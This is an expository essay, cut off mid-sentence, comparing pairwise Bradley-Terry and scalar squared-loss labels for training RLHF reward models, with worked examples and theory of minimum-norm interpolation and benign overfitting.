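# Pairwise or scalar labels for reward models: which generalises better when the model fits its training data exactly

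## Labels, training losses and tests: what is being compared

A reward model maps a prompt and a response to one number meant to measure the response's quality. Developers of language models use one because they cannot write down a formula for a clear or helpful answer, although people can usually recognise one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of responses, and developers train a reward model on those judgements and then train the language model towards responses that score highly. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into the score. Developers can also use the scores for best-of-N sampling, in which they draw several responses to one prompt and keep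 the one with the highest score.

Raters' judgements come in two main forms. Suppose a language model has written two explanations of why the sky is blue. One rater scores each for helpfulness from 0 to 4, giving explanation A a 3 and explanation B a 4. These scores are scalar labels, because each is a number given to a single response. Another rater compares the explanations and says that B is better. This is a pairwise label, a binary judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

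In this example, the comparison can be worked out from the two ratings, but not the reverse, since a harsher rater who would have marked 0 and 1 gives the same pairwise label. A comparison can also hold information that ratings lack, because five grades are coarse. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) points out that two responses can each earn a 3 while one is still preferable. Its annotators both rated and compared the same responses, and they consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

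### The two losses

A loss is a number that measures how badly a prediction fits a label, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the total loss small. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward that the model gives to response $y$ under prompt $x$. For a scalar label $s$, the standard choice is the squared loss, the squared difference between the predicted and the given label:

$$L_{\text{squared}} = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 .$$

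A pairwise label has no number to subtract, so it needs a model of how rewards produce preferences. The usual one dates from 1952 and bears the names of Bradley and Terry. It gives every item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

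where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 means even odds, a difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the judge prefers $i$, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Training then looks for rewards under which the observed preferences are as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the preferred response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, this amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss,

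$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) = \log\!\big(1+e^{-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))}\big).$$

The same formula is used in logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. Suppose the reward is itself a weighted sum, $r(x,y) = w\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers describing the prompt and response and $w$ is the list of weights. The reward difference is then $w\cdot\big(\phi(x,y_c)-\phi(x,y_r)\big)$, so Bradley-Terry training is exactly logistic regression in which each training example is the difference between two feature lists. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces this linear version to work from 1973. In a neural network the features also change during training, but the loss still depends on the rewards only through their difference.

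One consequence matters a good deal for everything that follows. Add any quantity $b(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone to both rewards:

$$\big(r(x,y_c)+b(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_r)+b(x)\big) = r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r).$$

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. If both responses in each pair answer the same prompt, the constant can also differ between prompts without changing the loss. Comparisons within prompts therefore can't tell a developer whether the responses to one prompt are better on the whole than the responses to another. Sun and colleagues argue for comparing responses across prompts as well, which does constrain the difference between two prompts' constants.

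The table gives both losses under four possible pairs of predicted rewards for the two explanations. Explanation A is rated 3, B is rated 4, and B is preferred. The squared loss is summed over the two explanations.

| Predicted rewards (A, B) | Bradley-Terry loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 0.313 | 0 |
| 103, 104 | 0.313 | 20,000 |
| 0, 10 | 0.00005 | 45 |
| 3.6, 3.4 | 0.798 | 0.72 |

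Shifting both rewards by 100 does not change the Bradley-Terry loss but makes the squared loss very large. The two losses also rank the predictions in the last two rows in opposite orders. Rewards of 0 and 10 order the explanations correctly and have the lower Bradley-Terry loss, but their squared loss is 45. Rewards of 3.6 and 3.4 order the explanations wrongly, but their squared loss is only 0.72.

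### Four choices that share one name

The words "pairwise" and "pointwise" mean different things in different papers. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses them for training losses. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) uses them for a trained model's output, so a pointwise model gives each response its own score and a pairwise model picks the best of the candidates. On that definition, an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss counts as pointwise, although its loss is pairwise. A developer can choose at least four things more or less independently: the label that raters supply, the loss, the number of responses the model takes as input at once, and the test.

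Lambert calls the choice between rankings and ratings the largest decision in collecting preference data. A label can be a single number and still be pairwise. Many annotation projects use a preference scale on which, for example, 1 means that response A is much better and 5 means that response B is much better. Wang and colleagues used such a scale, from −3 to 3, and left out the tie option so that annotators would look for small differences. Before training, developers commonly reduce these answers to which response was preferred, discarding the strength of the preference.

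The loss need not match the label. A developer with several rated responses to a prompt can take the highest-rated one, pair it with a lower-rated one and train on the result with the Bradley-Terry loss. Lambert gives this as the recipe behind UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose ratings came from GPT-4. The size of the rating gap can come along too. The developers of Llama 2, a Meta language model, subtracted a margin from the reward difference inside the loss, so that for responses rated 5 and 2 the loss becomes small only once the rewards differ by well over 3. Lee and colleagues analyse a loss that dispenses with logistic regression altogether and fits the gap between two ratings directly:

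$$\Big(\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)-(s_1-s_2)\Big)^2 .$$

For the two explanations, the target is a difference of exactly 1 in favour of B. This loss is pairwise, and any term that depends only on the prompt cancels, but it still uses the full numerical ratings. Sun and colleagues do the reverse, combining pairwise labels with a loss computed on each response separately. They label every preferred response a winner and every rejected one a loser, train an ordinary classifier on these labels, and use its log-odds of winning as the reward.

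A reward model's architecture determines what it takes as input. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes the conventional design, in which the model scores a prompt with one response, so comparing several responses takes a separate pass for each. Such a model uses pairs only during training, when the loss subtracts one response's score from another's. Some newer models that write an assessment before giving a score also use pairs only in training. *IRPM* (2026) trains one such model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, and the trained model takes a single response, writes a critique and then gives a numerical score.

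A judge that takes both responses together is a different kind of model. In the common "LLM-as-a-judge" set-up, a developer gives a language model the question, both answers and some instructions, and the model returns a verdict for A, for B or for a tie. Wang and colleagues trained such a judge, called a Pairwise Justifier, to write a comparison and then name the better response. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, built a pairwise judge for images of vehicles in generated driving video. Their network joins the features of two images in both orders, computes a score for each order and passes half the difference through the logistic function, so swapping the images always swaps the probabilities.

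A two-input judge compares two responses and gives neither a score of its own. Zhang and colleagues therefore generate 16 candidates, compare all 120 possible pairs and reward each candidate by the share of comparisons that it wins with a probability above 0.85. *Think Before You Score* (2026) objects that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates, and that a verdict may change when the responses swap places. It instead trains on pairwise preferences and scores responses one at a time. A two-input judge can also favour A over B, B over C and C over A, a pattern that no assignment of one number to each response can reproduce. Zhang and colleagues hold that direct comparison gives more robust judgements than scoring samples in isolation. They may well be right, but their claim is about the model's input when it scores, and does not settle whether comparisons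 or ratings make better training labels for a model that scores one response at a time.

The choice of test also affects what is being compared. RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, has 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. A model earns credit for a task when it ranks the chosen response higher, so adding 100 to all its rewards or dividing them all by ten would not change its result. Some tests also restrict the architecture. *CE-RM* (2026) has no RewardBench2 results for models that compare two responses, because the benchmark's design does not admit them. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) applies a similar restriction by choice. It ranks images by single-image scores, even for models that could take two images together, on the grounds that single scores are easier to use for filtering and reinforcement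 learning.

Interpreting an experiment requires knowing which of these choices changed. Lee and colleagues cite work on mathematical reasoning that used numerical values from a search procedure as labels throughout. In that work, pairing the values for a Bradley-Terry loss gave better accuracy than regression on them. This is evidence about losses, since no one collected comparisons. Wang and colleagues compared a model trained on ratings with the squared loss to one trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. Both the label and the loss differed, so a gap between the models could come from either.

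### Value error and ranking error

How good a reward model is depends on the measure, and the theory repeatedly uses two. Value error is the mean squared difference between predicted and true reward on new data. Ranking error is the share of new pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order. The true reward is an idealisation that is easy to define in a mathematical model but hard to obtain in practice, where held-out human labels have to be used instead.

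Take three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 3, and a model that predicts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. All three pairs are in the right order, so the ranking error is zero. The value error is

$$\frac{0.9^2 + 1.8^2 + 2.7^2}{3} = 3.78 .$$

A model that predicts zero for every response has a value error of 4.67, so by this measure a perfect ranking is only slightly better than no information. A model that predicts 2 for every response has a value error of 0.67 but cannot rank any pair.

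A model with no value error must also rank perfectly, but a small value error does not guarantee correct ranking when the responses' rewards are close together. If the true rewards are 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 and the model predicts them in reverse, the value error is below 0.001 and every pair is in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues use an intermediate measure, the mean squared error after subtracting from each reward the average for its prompt. This error is zero for a model that gets every difference within a prompt right, even if it is wrong about how prompts compare. It is still large for the model that shrank 1, 2 and 3 to a tenth of their size.

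### Fitting every training label

Modern neural networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable parameters or features than training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, lists extreme overparameterisation among the things that modern architectures add to the field's classical questions. Such a model can often interpolate, which means it fits every training label exactly, including any noise. If a tired rater gave a poor response a 4, an interpolating model also gives it a 4.

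A small linear model illustrates this freedom. Suppose the two explanations are the only training data and the model has three features. The first is 1 for A and 0 for B, the second is 0 for A and 1 for B, and the third is 1 for both because it describes the prompt they share. The weights (3, 4, 0) fit the ratings exactly, giving rewards of 3 and 4, and so do the weights (0, 1, 3). But for a response to another prompt, with features (1, 1, 0), the first set of weights gives a reward of 7 and the second a reward of 1. The training data provide no basis for preferring either, so choosing among the exact fits requires another criterion. Theorists mostly study the fit with the shortest weight vector, called the minimum-norm interpolator.

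For pairwise labels, an exact fit means that the model puts every training pair in the labelled order, including mislabelled pairs. This is a much looser requirement than an exact fit to ratings, which fixes the model's output on each training response. In the small example, the pairwise labels require only that the second weight exceed the first, and the weight on the shared feature can be anything. The Bradley-Terry loss also never reaches zero. Once all the training pairs are in the labelled order, doubling every reward lowers the loss again, so the labels no longer fix the scale of the rewards.

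Suppose a developer has an overparameterised reward model and a fixed set of responses, can pay for either comparisons or ratings, and trains until the model fits every label. There are then two questions: which labels give the lower ranking error on new pairs, and which give values that the developer can use directly, for instance in a training algorithm that multiplies each update by the reward. The second question doesn't matter to someone who only wants to pick the best of several responses. Sun and colleagues base their case on that kind of use, arguing that a reward model need only preserve the order of the true rewards. But caring only about order isn't enough to favour comparisons, because a model fitted to ratings also orders responses, and it may order them well even when its values are as far off as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

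## Minimum-norm interpolation: how an exact fit can still predict well

The minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest of the weight vectors that fit the ratings exactly, has an explicit formula, or closed form. To write it down, put the feature lists of the $n$ training responses into the rows of a matrix $\Phi$ with $p$ columns, one per feature, and put the ratings into a list $s$. The interpolator minimises $\|w\|^2$ subject to $\Phi w = s$. If no training response's feature list is a combination of the others, the solution is

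$$\hat w = \Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}s .$$

The $n \times n$ matrix $\Phi\Phi^\top$ holds the dot products between the training responses' feature lists. The formula follows because any exact fit is a weighted sum of the training feature lists plus a remainder perpendicular to all of them. The remainder adds length without changing any training prediction, so the shortest fit has none. The shortest fit is therefore $\Phi^\top a$ for some list of numbers $a$, and the requirement $\Phi\Phi^\top a = s$ determines $a$.

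The two explanations rated 3 and 4 each have one feature of their own and share a third. The formula gives these features the weights (2/3, 5/3, 7/3), with the shared feature last. The squared length of these weights is 8.67, compared with 25 for (3, 4, 0) and 10 for (0, 1, 3), which also fit both ratings exactly. The shared feature gets the largest weight because increasing it raises both predictions.

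Theorists care about this fit because ordinary training finds it. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For the squared loss on one response with features $\phi_i$ and rating $s_i$, that step is a multiple of $(s_i - w\cdot\phi_i)\,\phi_i$, so it lies along the response's feature list. Weights that start at zero therefore remain a weighted sum of the training feature lists and never gain a perpendicular part. If training continues until the loss is zero, the result is the minimum-norm interpolator. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) proves this for any iterative method whose end point is such a sum, and for any loss that reaches zero at a single prediction. Weights that start elsewhere keep any perpendicular part they began with, so the final fit depends on the starting point.

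### How the fit divides weight between features

Suppose the true reward is simply the first of two features, so the true weights are (1, 0). The only training response has features (3, 1) and an accurate rating of 3. With one example the closed form reduces to

$$\hat w = \frac{s\,\phi}{\phi\cdot\phi} = \frac{3}{10}\,(3,1) = (0.9,\ 0.3).$$

The weights are in the ratio 3 to 1, the same as the feature values. The contributions to the prediction are 2.7 and 0.3, a ratio of 9 to 1, because a feature's scale affects both its weight and its value. On a new response with features (3, −1), the model predicts 2.4, but the true value is 3. Half of that error comes from the first weight, which is a tenth too small, and half from the second feature, which should have no effect.

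If the training response's features had been (1, 1) and its rating 1, the weights would have been (0.5, 0.5). The data can't show which feature accounts for the rating, so the fit attributes more of it to the feature with the larger scale. In effect, minimum-norm interpolation assumes that the features with large variance are the ones that matter, and a developer who multiplies one feature by ten changes that assumption.

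Now suppose the rater mistakenly gives the first response a 4. The weights become (1.2, 0.4), so the mistake mostly changes the weight on the feature that matters, and there are no other examples to average it out. With many examples and a very large number of weak features, fitting the mistakes mostly changes the weights on the weak features instead.

### Hiding noise in weak features

Take $n$ training responses and one strong feature with variance 1, which carries the true reward with weight $w^*$. Add $m$ weak features, each with variance $v$ and no bearing on the true reward, and let every rating include random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. All features are independent with mean zero. If $m$ is much larger than $n$, the weak parts of two different responses are nearly perpendicular, because thousands of small unrelated products cancel. Each response's weak part has a squared length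 of about $mv$. The weak features therefore add about $mv$ to every diagonal entry of $\Phi\Phi^\top$ and very little anywhere else. Putting this into the closed form gives the weight on the strong feature:

$$\hat w_1 \approx \frac{\sum_i \phi_{i1}s_i}{\sum_i \phi_{i1}^2 + mv} \approx \frac{n}{n+mv}\,w^* .$$

This is the formula for ridge regression with a penalty of $mv$, where ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights to the squared loss. So the interpolator has a penalty built in, although its loss doesn't include one. The noise in the numerator averages out over the $n$ responses.

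The weak features make the fit exact by fitting whatever the strong feature leaves over, which is mostly noise. Each training response has its own direction in the space of weak features, nearly orthogonal to those of the other responses. If a tired rater gave a poor response a 4, small weights along that response's direction can reproduce the 4, and a new response hardly overlaps with that direction. The squared length of the vector of weak weights is about $n\sigma^2/(mv)$. Multiplying by the variance $v$ of each weak feature gives the mean squared error that these weights add to a new prediction, about $n\sigma^2/m$.

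The fit keeps most of the true weight if the total weak variance $mv$ is small compared with $n$, and the noise does little harm if the number $m$ of weak features is large compared with $n$. The table gives approximate averages for Gaussian features with 100 training responses, $w^*=1$ and $\sigma^2=1$. For comparison, a model that always predicts zero has a value error of 1.

| Weak features ($m$) | Variance of each ($v$) | Share of the true weight kept | Value error |
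|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The top two rows have the same total weak variance, 10, and both fits keep nearly all of the true weight. But in the row with only 200 weak features, the private directions overlap, so each rater's mistakes affect the predictions for new responses. The bottom row has more than enough features to absorb the noise, but the irrelevant features are as strong as the true one and take almost all of its weight.

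Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, describe the loss of true weight as signal "bleeding" into other features. They also show that fitting noisy labels exactly always adds some value error, but that under mild conditions the smallest possible added error falls to zero as the number of features grows. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, name the two quantities survival, the fraction of the true weight that the fit keeps, and contamination, the typical error that wrongly weighted features add.

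### The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues

Real features don't come in one strong and many identical weak ones. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out the general case. Overfitting is benign in their sense if the fit reproduces every noisy label and still predicts almost as well as the best possible weights. They rotate the features into uncorrelated directions and list the variances along them in descending order, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ This list is the feature spectrum, and two numbers summarise what remains of it after the first $k$ directions:

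$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

Both are effective ranks, which count directions but give weaker ones less weight. If all the remaining variances are equal, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. If one variance is much larger than the rest combined, both are close to 1. In between, $R_k$ is never smaller than $r_k$.

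The theorem splits the spectrum at $k^*$, the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least $bn$, where $b$ is a constant above 1. Directions up to $k^*$ are strong, and the rest form a tail with enough room for the noise. Provided that $k^*$ is less than a fixed fraction of $n$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{value error} \le c\,\|w^*\|^2\lambda_1\max\!\left\{\sqrt{\tfrac{r_0}{n}},\ \tfrac{r_0}{n},\ \sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right\} + c\log(1/\delta)\,\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right),$$

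where $c$ is another constant, $w^*$ is now the whole vector of true weights and $\sigma^2$ measures the size of the label noise.

The term with $r_0$ bounds the loss of signal. Since $r_0$ is the total variance divided by the largest variance, the term is small when a few directions hold most of the variance. The term $k^*/n$ is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ weights from $n$ noisy examples, which is present even without interpolation. The last term, $n/R_{k^*}$, is the error from fitting noise in the tail, and it corresponds to $n/m$ in the simple model. In the top row of the table, $r_0$ is 11 and $R_1$ is 10,000. With $k^*=1$ this gives $r_0/n = 0.11$, $k^*/n=0.01$ and $n/R_1=0.01$. The constants are unspecified, so the theorem describes how the error scales but can't replace the table.

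The noise part of the bound is tight. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the expected error is at least a constant times $\sigma^2(k^*/n+n/R_{k^*})$, and that it stays above a fixed multiple of $\sigma^2$ if $k^*$ is too large a fraction of $n$. The middle row of the table comes close to that failure because the effective rank of its tail is only twice the number of examples.

The two requirements for benign overfitting thus conflict. The variances must fall quickly enough that their sum is small next to $n$, but the tail must be flat and long enough to have a high effective rank. If there are infinitely many directions and $\lambda_i$ falls as $1/i^2$, then $r_k$ is only about $k$, so the split comes after roughly $bn$ directions and the error from noise does not vanish as $n$ grows. If $\lambda_i$ falls as $1/i$, the total variance is infinite. Within the family $\lambda_i = i^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(i+1)$,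 the only benign spectra have $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$.

Overfitting is benign under much broader conditions when the number of features is large but finite. Bartlett and colleagues take variances that fall exponentially, which is far too fast for benign overfitting by itself, and add the same small variance to each of $p$ directions. Overfitting is then benign exactly when $p$ grows faster than $n$ and the total added variance is small compared with $n$, but not exponentially small.

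### Why equal-variance features fail

Features with equal variance give the tail all the room it could want, and the fit still fails when they far outnumber the examples. Here $r_0 = p$, so the signal term grows like $p/n$. The geometry is simple. The fitted weights lie in the space spanned by $n$ training feature lists, and with equal variances that space points in random directions within the full $p$ dimensions. It captures on average a fraction $n/p$ of the true weight vector's squared length, and the training data contain no trace of the rest. For independent Gaussian features with variance 1, the expected value error is

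$$\Big(1-\frac{n}{p}\Big)\|w^*\|^2 + \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}.$$

As $p$ grows, the noise term vanishes and the error approaches $\|w^*\|^2$, the error of a model that always predicts zero. Reducing $p$ towards $n$ preserves more of the signal but makes the noise term grow sharply. If the noise variance is as large as $\|w^*\|^2$, the noise term always adds more error than the recovered signal removes, so no number of features above $n+1$ beats predicting zero.

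To predict well, an exact fit needs both a good spectrum and true weights that lie in the strong directions. The bound above covers the worst case because it uses only the length of $w^*$. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum $\ell_q$-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, 2026) states the sharper conditions that later work established as necessary and sufficient. One of them requires the part of the true reward that depends on tail directions to vanish. In a reward model, if what raters value appears only in weak features, a minimum-norm fit to their ratings will therefore treat it much as it treats noise.

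### When the labels are not a weighted sum of features

All of this assumes that the linear model is well specified, meaning that the average rating for given features is exactly a weighted sum of them. Shamir drops that assumption and finds that benign overfitting generally disappears. His setting has a fixed number of ordinary features plus a high-dimensional tail in which different examples are nearly perpendicular. As data and dimension grow, the weights on the ordinary features approach those of a weighted least-squares fit, in which each example counts in inverse proportion to the squared length of its tail. Examples with long tails count for less because small weights on the tail are enough to fit their labels.

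The weighting is harmless when the model is well specified, because every weighting leads to the same true weights. When the model is misspecified, the weighting can make its predictions much worse. In one of Shamir's examples, the label is $e^{x}$, where the single ordinary feature $x$ is uniform between $-a$ and $a$, and the squared tail length is proportional to the label. For $a=1$, the best linear weight on $x$ is about 1.10, but the minimum-norm weight converges to 0. The fit therefore ends up ignoring the only useful feature, even with more data.

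That example depends on a close link between labels and tail lengths. If the tail were independent of everything else and equally long for every example, the weighting would be uniform and the fit would approach the best linear weights. Reward models could plausibly have such a link in their data, but this would need to be tested. Longer responses might have both higher ratings and more idiosyncratic features, and training would then give them less weight. Shamir considers a well-specified model the exception in practice, and this is probably true for human ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 as well.

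Even when the model is well specified, an exact fit predicts well only under the right loss. Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between prediction and rating instead of the squared difference. A model that fits every label exactly has zero loss either way, so training from zero ends at the same minimum-norm weights. But the best prediction is the median rating under absolute loss and the mean under squared loss. If the noise is skewed, these differ, and the same weights can't approach both. The same problem arises when the model passes its weighted sum through a fixed nonlinear curve before comparing it with the label. Fitting the labels exactly then means applying the curve's inverse to noisy labels, and noise that averaged zero before this step generally doesn't afterwards. Shamir's results for binary labels and the maximum-margin classifier are much more favourable.

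### Other norms and non-Gaussian features

The Euclidean length matters because gradient descent favours it, but developers often train with other optimisers, such as Adam. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) point out in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* that Adam is known in various regimes to select the minimum-$\ell_\infty$-norm interpolator, which is the exact fit whose largest absolute weight is as small as possible. The $\ell_q$ norm raises the absolute weights to the power $q$, adds them up and takes the $q$-th root. The Euclidean norm is the case $q=2$, and $q=1$ gives the sum of absolute weights.

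Only the Euclidean case has a simple closed form, and proofs for other norms long assumed Gaussian features. Barzilai and Shamir prove benign overfitting for every $q$ above 1, including $q = \infty$, when the features are independent and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Adamczak and colleagues cover finite $q$ above 1 under other sets of assumptions, one of which places only mild conditions on the features' moments.

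The choice of norm can let an exact fit predict well even when all features have equal variance. Adamczak and colleagues recall an earlier result for Gaussian features of this kind, only one of which matters. With about $n^2$ features, minimising the $\ell_q$ norm with $q$ slightly above 1 gives an error that falls nearly as fast as $\sigma^2/n$. At $q=1$ the error falls only as $\sigma^2/\log n$, because the fit concentrates its weight on few features and so spreads the noise less thinly.

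When the features aren't Gaussian, benign overfitting can fail for $q=1$. Barzilai and Shamir construct noise and features that equal plus or minus a constant, for which the error is at least $\sigma^2\log(n)/9$ with probability at least one fifth. This bound grows with $n$, whereas Gaussian features with the same variances would give benign overfitting. The construction needs exponentially many features in $n$, so that every pattern of signs across the training set occurs in some feature. The fit then minimises the largest leftover error on any training example instead of the sum of squares, and a few extreme labels can move it arbitrarily far. The $\ell_1$ fit also generalised clearly worse than the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ fits in an experiment of modest size, with 75 examples and 2,000 cosine features.

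The guarantee also holds for the $\ell_\infty$ fit, but under stricter conditions. With $m$ weak features of variance $v$, the Euclidean fit needs $mv$ to be much smaller than $n$, while the sufficient condition for the $\ell_\infty$ fit is that $m^2v$ be much smaller than $n$. In the top row of the table, $mv$ is 10 and $m^2v$ is 100,000, with 100 training examples. With these numbers, Barzilai and Shamir's approximation gives an $\ell_\infty$ fit that keeps only about 5% of the true weight, while the Euclidean fit keeps 91%. So on the same features and ratings, gradient descent can overfit benignly while an optimiser that favours the $\ell_\infty$ norm can produce nearly useless values.

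Very wide neural networks behave approximately like linear models in a huge fixed set of features. Bartlett and colleagues note that the spectra of those features can have the heavy tail required for benign overfitting. But the theorem does not apply directly, because it requires features built from independent components, and these are not.

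## Why signs can be learned where values cannot

A minimum-norm fit that gives most of the true weight to irrelevant features predicts values that are far too small. It can still get the signs right, because shrinking a prediction towards zero doesn't change its sign. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that, for some feature spectra, exact fits of this kind become perfect at predicting signs as the training set grows, while their value predictions become no better than always predicting zero.

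### One true feature among many

In their model each example has $d$ independent Gaussian features with mean zero, and feature $j$ has variance $\lambda_j$. Only one of them, feature $t$, affects the true value:

$$z = \frac{\phi_t}{\sqrt{\lambda_t}} .$$

The division gives $z$ a variance of 1 whatever the feature's scale. One can read $z$ as a reward measured relative to its average, so a positive $z$ means better than average. An example can be a single response or, as in linear Bradley-Terry training, the difference between two responses' feature lists.

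A real label is $z$, without noise. A binary label is the sign of $z$, +1 or −1, flipped with a fixed probability $\nu^*$ below one half. The learner doesn't know which feature matters and takes the minimum-norm interpolator of whichever labels it has. For binary labels, the interpolator has the same closed form as before, with +1s and −1s in place of the ratings. Both tests ignore label noise. Value error compares the prediction with $z$, and sign error is the probability that the prediction for a new example has a different sign from $z$.

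The assumption of one true feature also covers cases where the true value depends on several features of equal variance. Rotating the feature axes can make the value depend on a single feature, and it does not change the Euclidean length of a weight vector.

### Both errors from two numbers

Write $\hat w_j$ for the fitted weight on feature $j$. The true weight is $1/\sqrt{\lambda_t}$, so survival and contamination, the latter measured as a standard deviation, are

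$$\mathrm{SU} = \sqrt{\lambda_t}\,\hat w_t, \qquad \mathrm{CN} = \sqrt{\sum_{j\neq t}\lambda_j \hat w_j^2}.$$

A weighted sum of independent Gaussian features is itself Gaussian, so the prediction for a new example is

$$f = \mathrm{SU}\cdot z + \mathrm{CN}\cdot v,$$

where $v$ is a standard Gaussian variable independent of $z$. Both error formulas follow from this line. The prediction misses the true value by $(1-\mathrm{SU})z - \mathrm{CN}\,v$, and since $z$ and $v$ are independent with variance 1, the mean square of this is

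$$\text{value error} = (1-\mathrm{SU})^2 + \mathrm{CN}^2 .$$

The sign is wrong when $z$ and $f$ have opposite signs, that is, when $\mathrm{SU}\,z^2 + \mathrm{CN}\,zv < 0$. Dividing by $\mathrm{CN}\,z^2$ turns this into $v/z < -\mathrm{SU}/\mathrm{CN}$. The ratio of two independent standard Gaussians has a Cauchy distribution, which falls below $-x$ with probability $\tfrac12 - \tfrac1\pi\arctan x$. Hence

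$$\text{sign error} = \frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{SU}}{\mathrm{CN}}\right).$$

For a small value error, survival must be close to 1 and contamination close to 0. For a small sign error, contamination only has to be small relative to survival, and survival itself can be tiny. The two requirements can rank predictors in opposite orders:

| Survival | Contamination | Value error | Sign error |
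|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 3.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 10.2% |

The predictor in the first row is much less accurate on values than the other but makes far fewer sign errors. For a true value of 2, it predicts about 0.2, give or take 0.01, while the other predicts about 1.8, give or take 0.3. Both nearly always get the sign right on an example that large, and most sign errors come from examples with true values near zero. For a true value of 0.2, the first predicts 0.02, give or take 0.01, and gets the sign wrong about 2% of the time. The second predicts 0.18, give or take 0.3, and gets it wrong about 27% of the time.

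The sign formula also gives the ranking error for two independent new examples, because taking their difference multiplies the typical size of both the true part and the contamination by $\sqrt2$, so their ratio stays the same.

### Why the lost weight does so little harm

A fit can give nine tenths of the true weight to the wrong features and still have contamination of only 0.01. A version of the model that Muthukumar and colleagues solve by hand shows how this happens. The inputs are $n$ evenly spaced points between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the features are sines and cosines of increasing frequency, and the true function is $\cos x$. On those $n$ points, some higher-frequency cosines, called aliases in signal processing, take exactly the same values as $\cos x$, so they are indistinguishable from the true feature in the training data.

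Suppose that there are $K$ aliases and that the true feature has $\lambda$ times the variance of each. The fit gives weight $a$ to $\cos x$ and weight $b$ to every alias. An exact fit requires $a + Kb = 1$, and the minimum-norm rule minimises $a^2/\lambda + Kb^2$. The solution is

$$a = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+K}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{\lambda+K}.$$

Survival is $a$. On a training point all the aliases agree with one another, so together they contribute $Kb$ times the true value. On a new point they are uncorrelated, so their contributions mostly cancel and the typical total is only $\sqrt K\,b$. This gives

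$$\mathrm{SU} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+K}, \qquad \mathrm{CN} = \frac{\sqrt K}{\lambda+K}, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{SU}}{\mathrm{CN}} = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt K}.$$

With 10,000 aliases and $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the aliases supply 91% of every training prediction. Survival is 0.091 and contamination is 0.0091, close to the first row of the table. The values are accurate only if $\lambda$ is much larger than $K$, here 10,000, but the signs are accurate as long as $\lambda$ is much larger than $\sqrt K$, here 100. When $\lambda$ is between these two thresholds, the signs are good and the values are bad.

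The contamination in this version isn't Gaussian, so the arctangent formula doesn't apply exactly. Muthukumar and colleagues instead bound the sign error. The sign can be wrong only if $\cos x$ is unusually close to zero or the contamination is unusually large, and they show that both become rare when $\lambda$ is much larger than $\sqrt K$. Whether the signs must fail below that threshold remains open for sines and cosines.

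Independent Gaussian features have no exact aliases. But when features far outnumber examples, combinations of weak features can reproduce the true feature's values on the training set, and the same arithmetic holds approximately. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the signs fail for Gaussian features.

### The three regimes

The theorem concerns a spectrum with two levels, where everything depends on the number of examples $n$ through three exponents, $p$, $q$ and $r$. (These letters have no connection with the number of features, the norms or the effective ranks above.) There are $d = n^p$ features, with $p$ above 1. Of these, $n^r$ are strong, with $r$ at least 0 and below 1, and the true feature is one of them. The strong features share a fraction $n^{-q}$ of the total variance, which equals $d$. The variances are therefore

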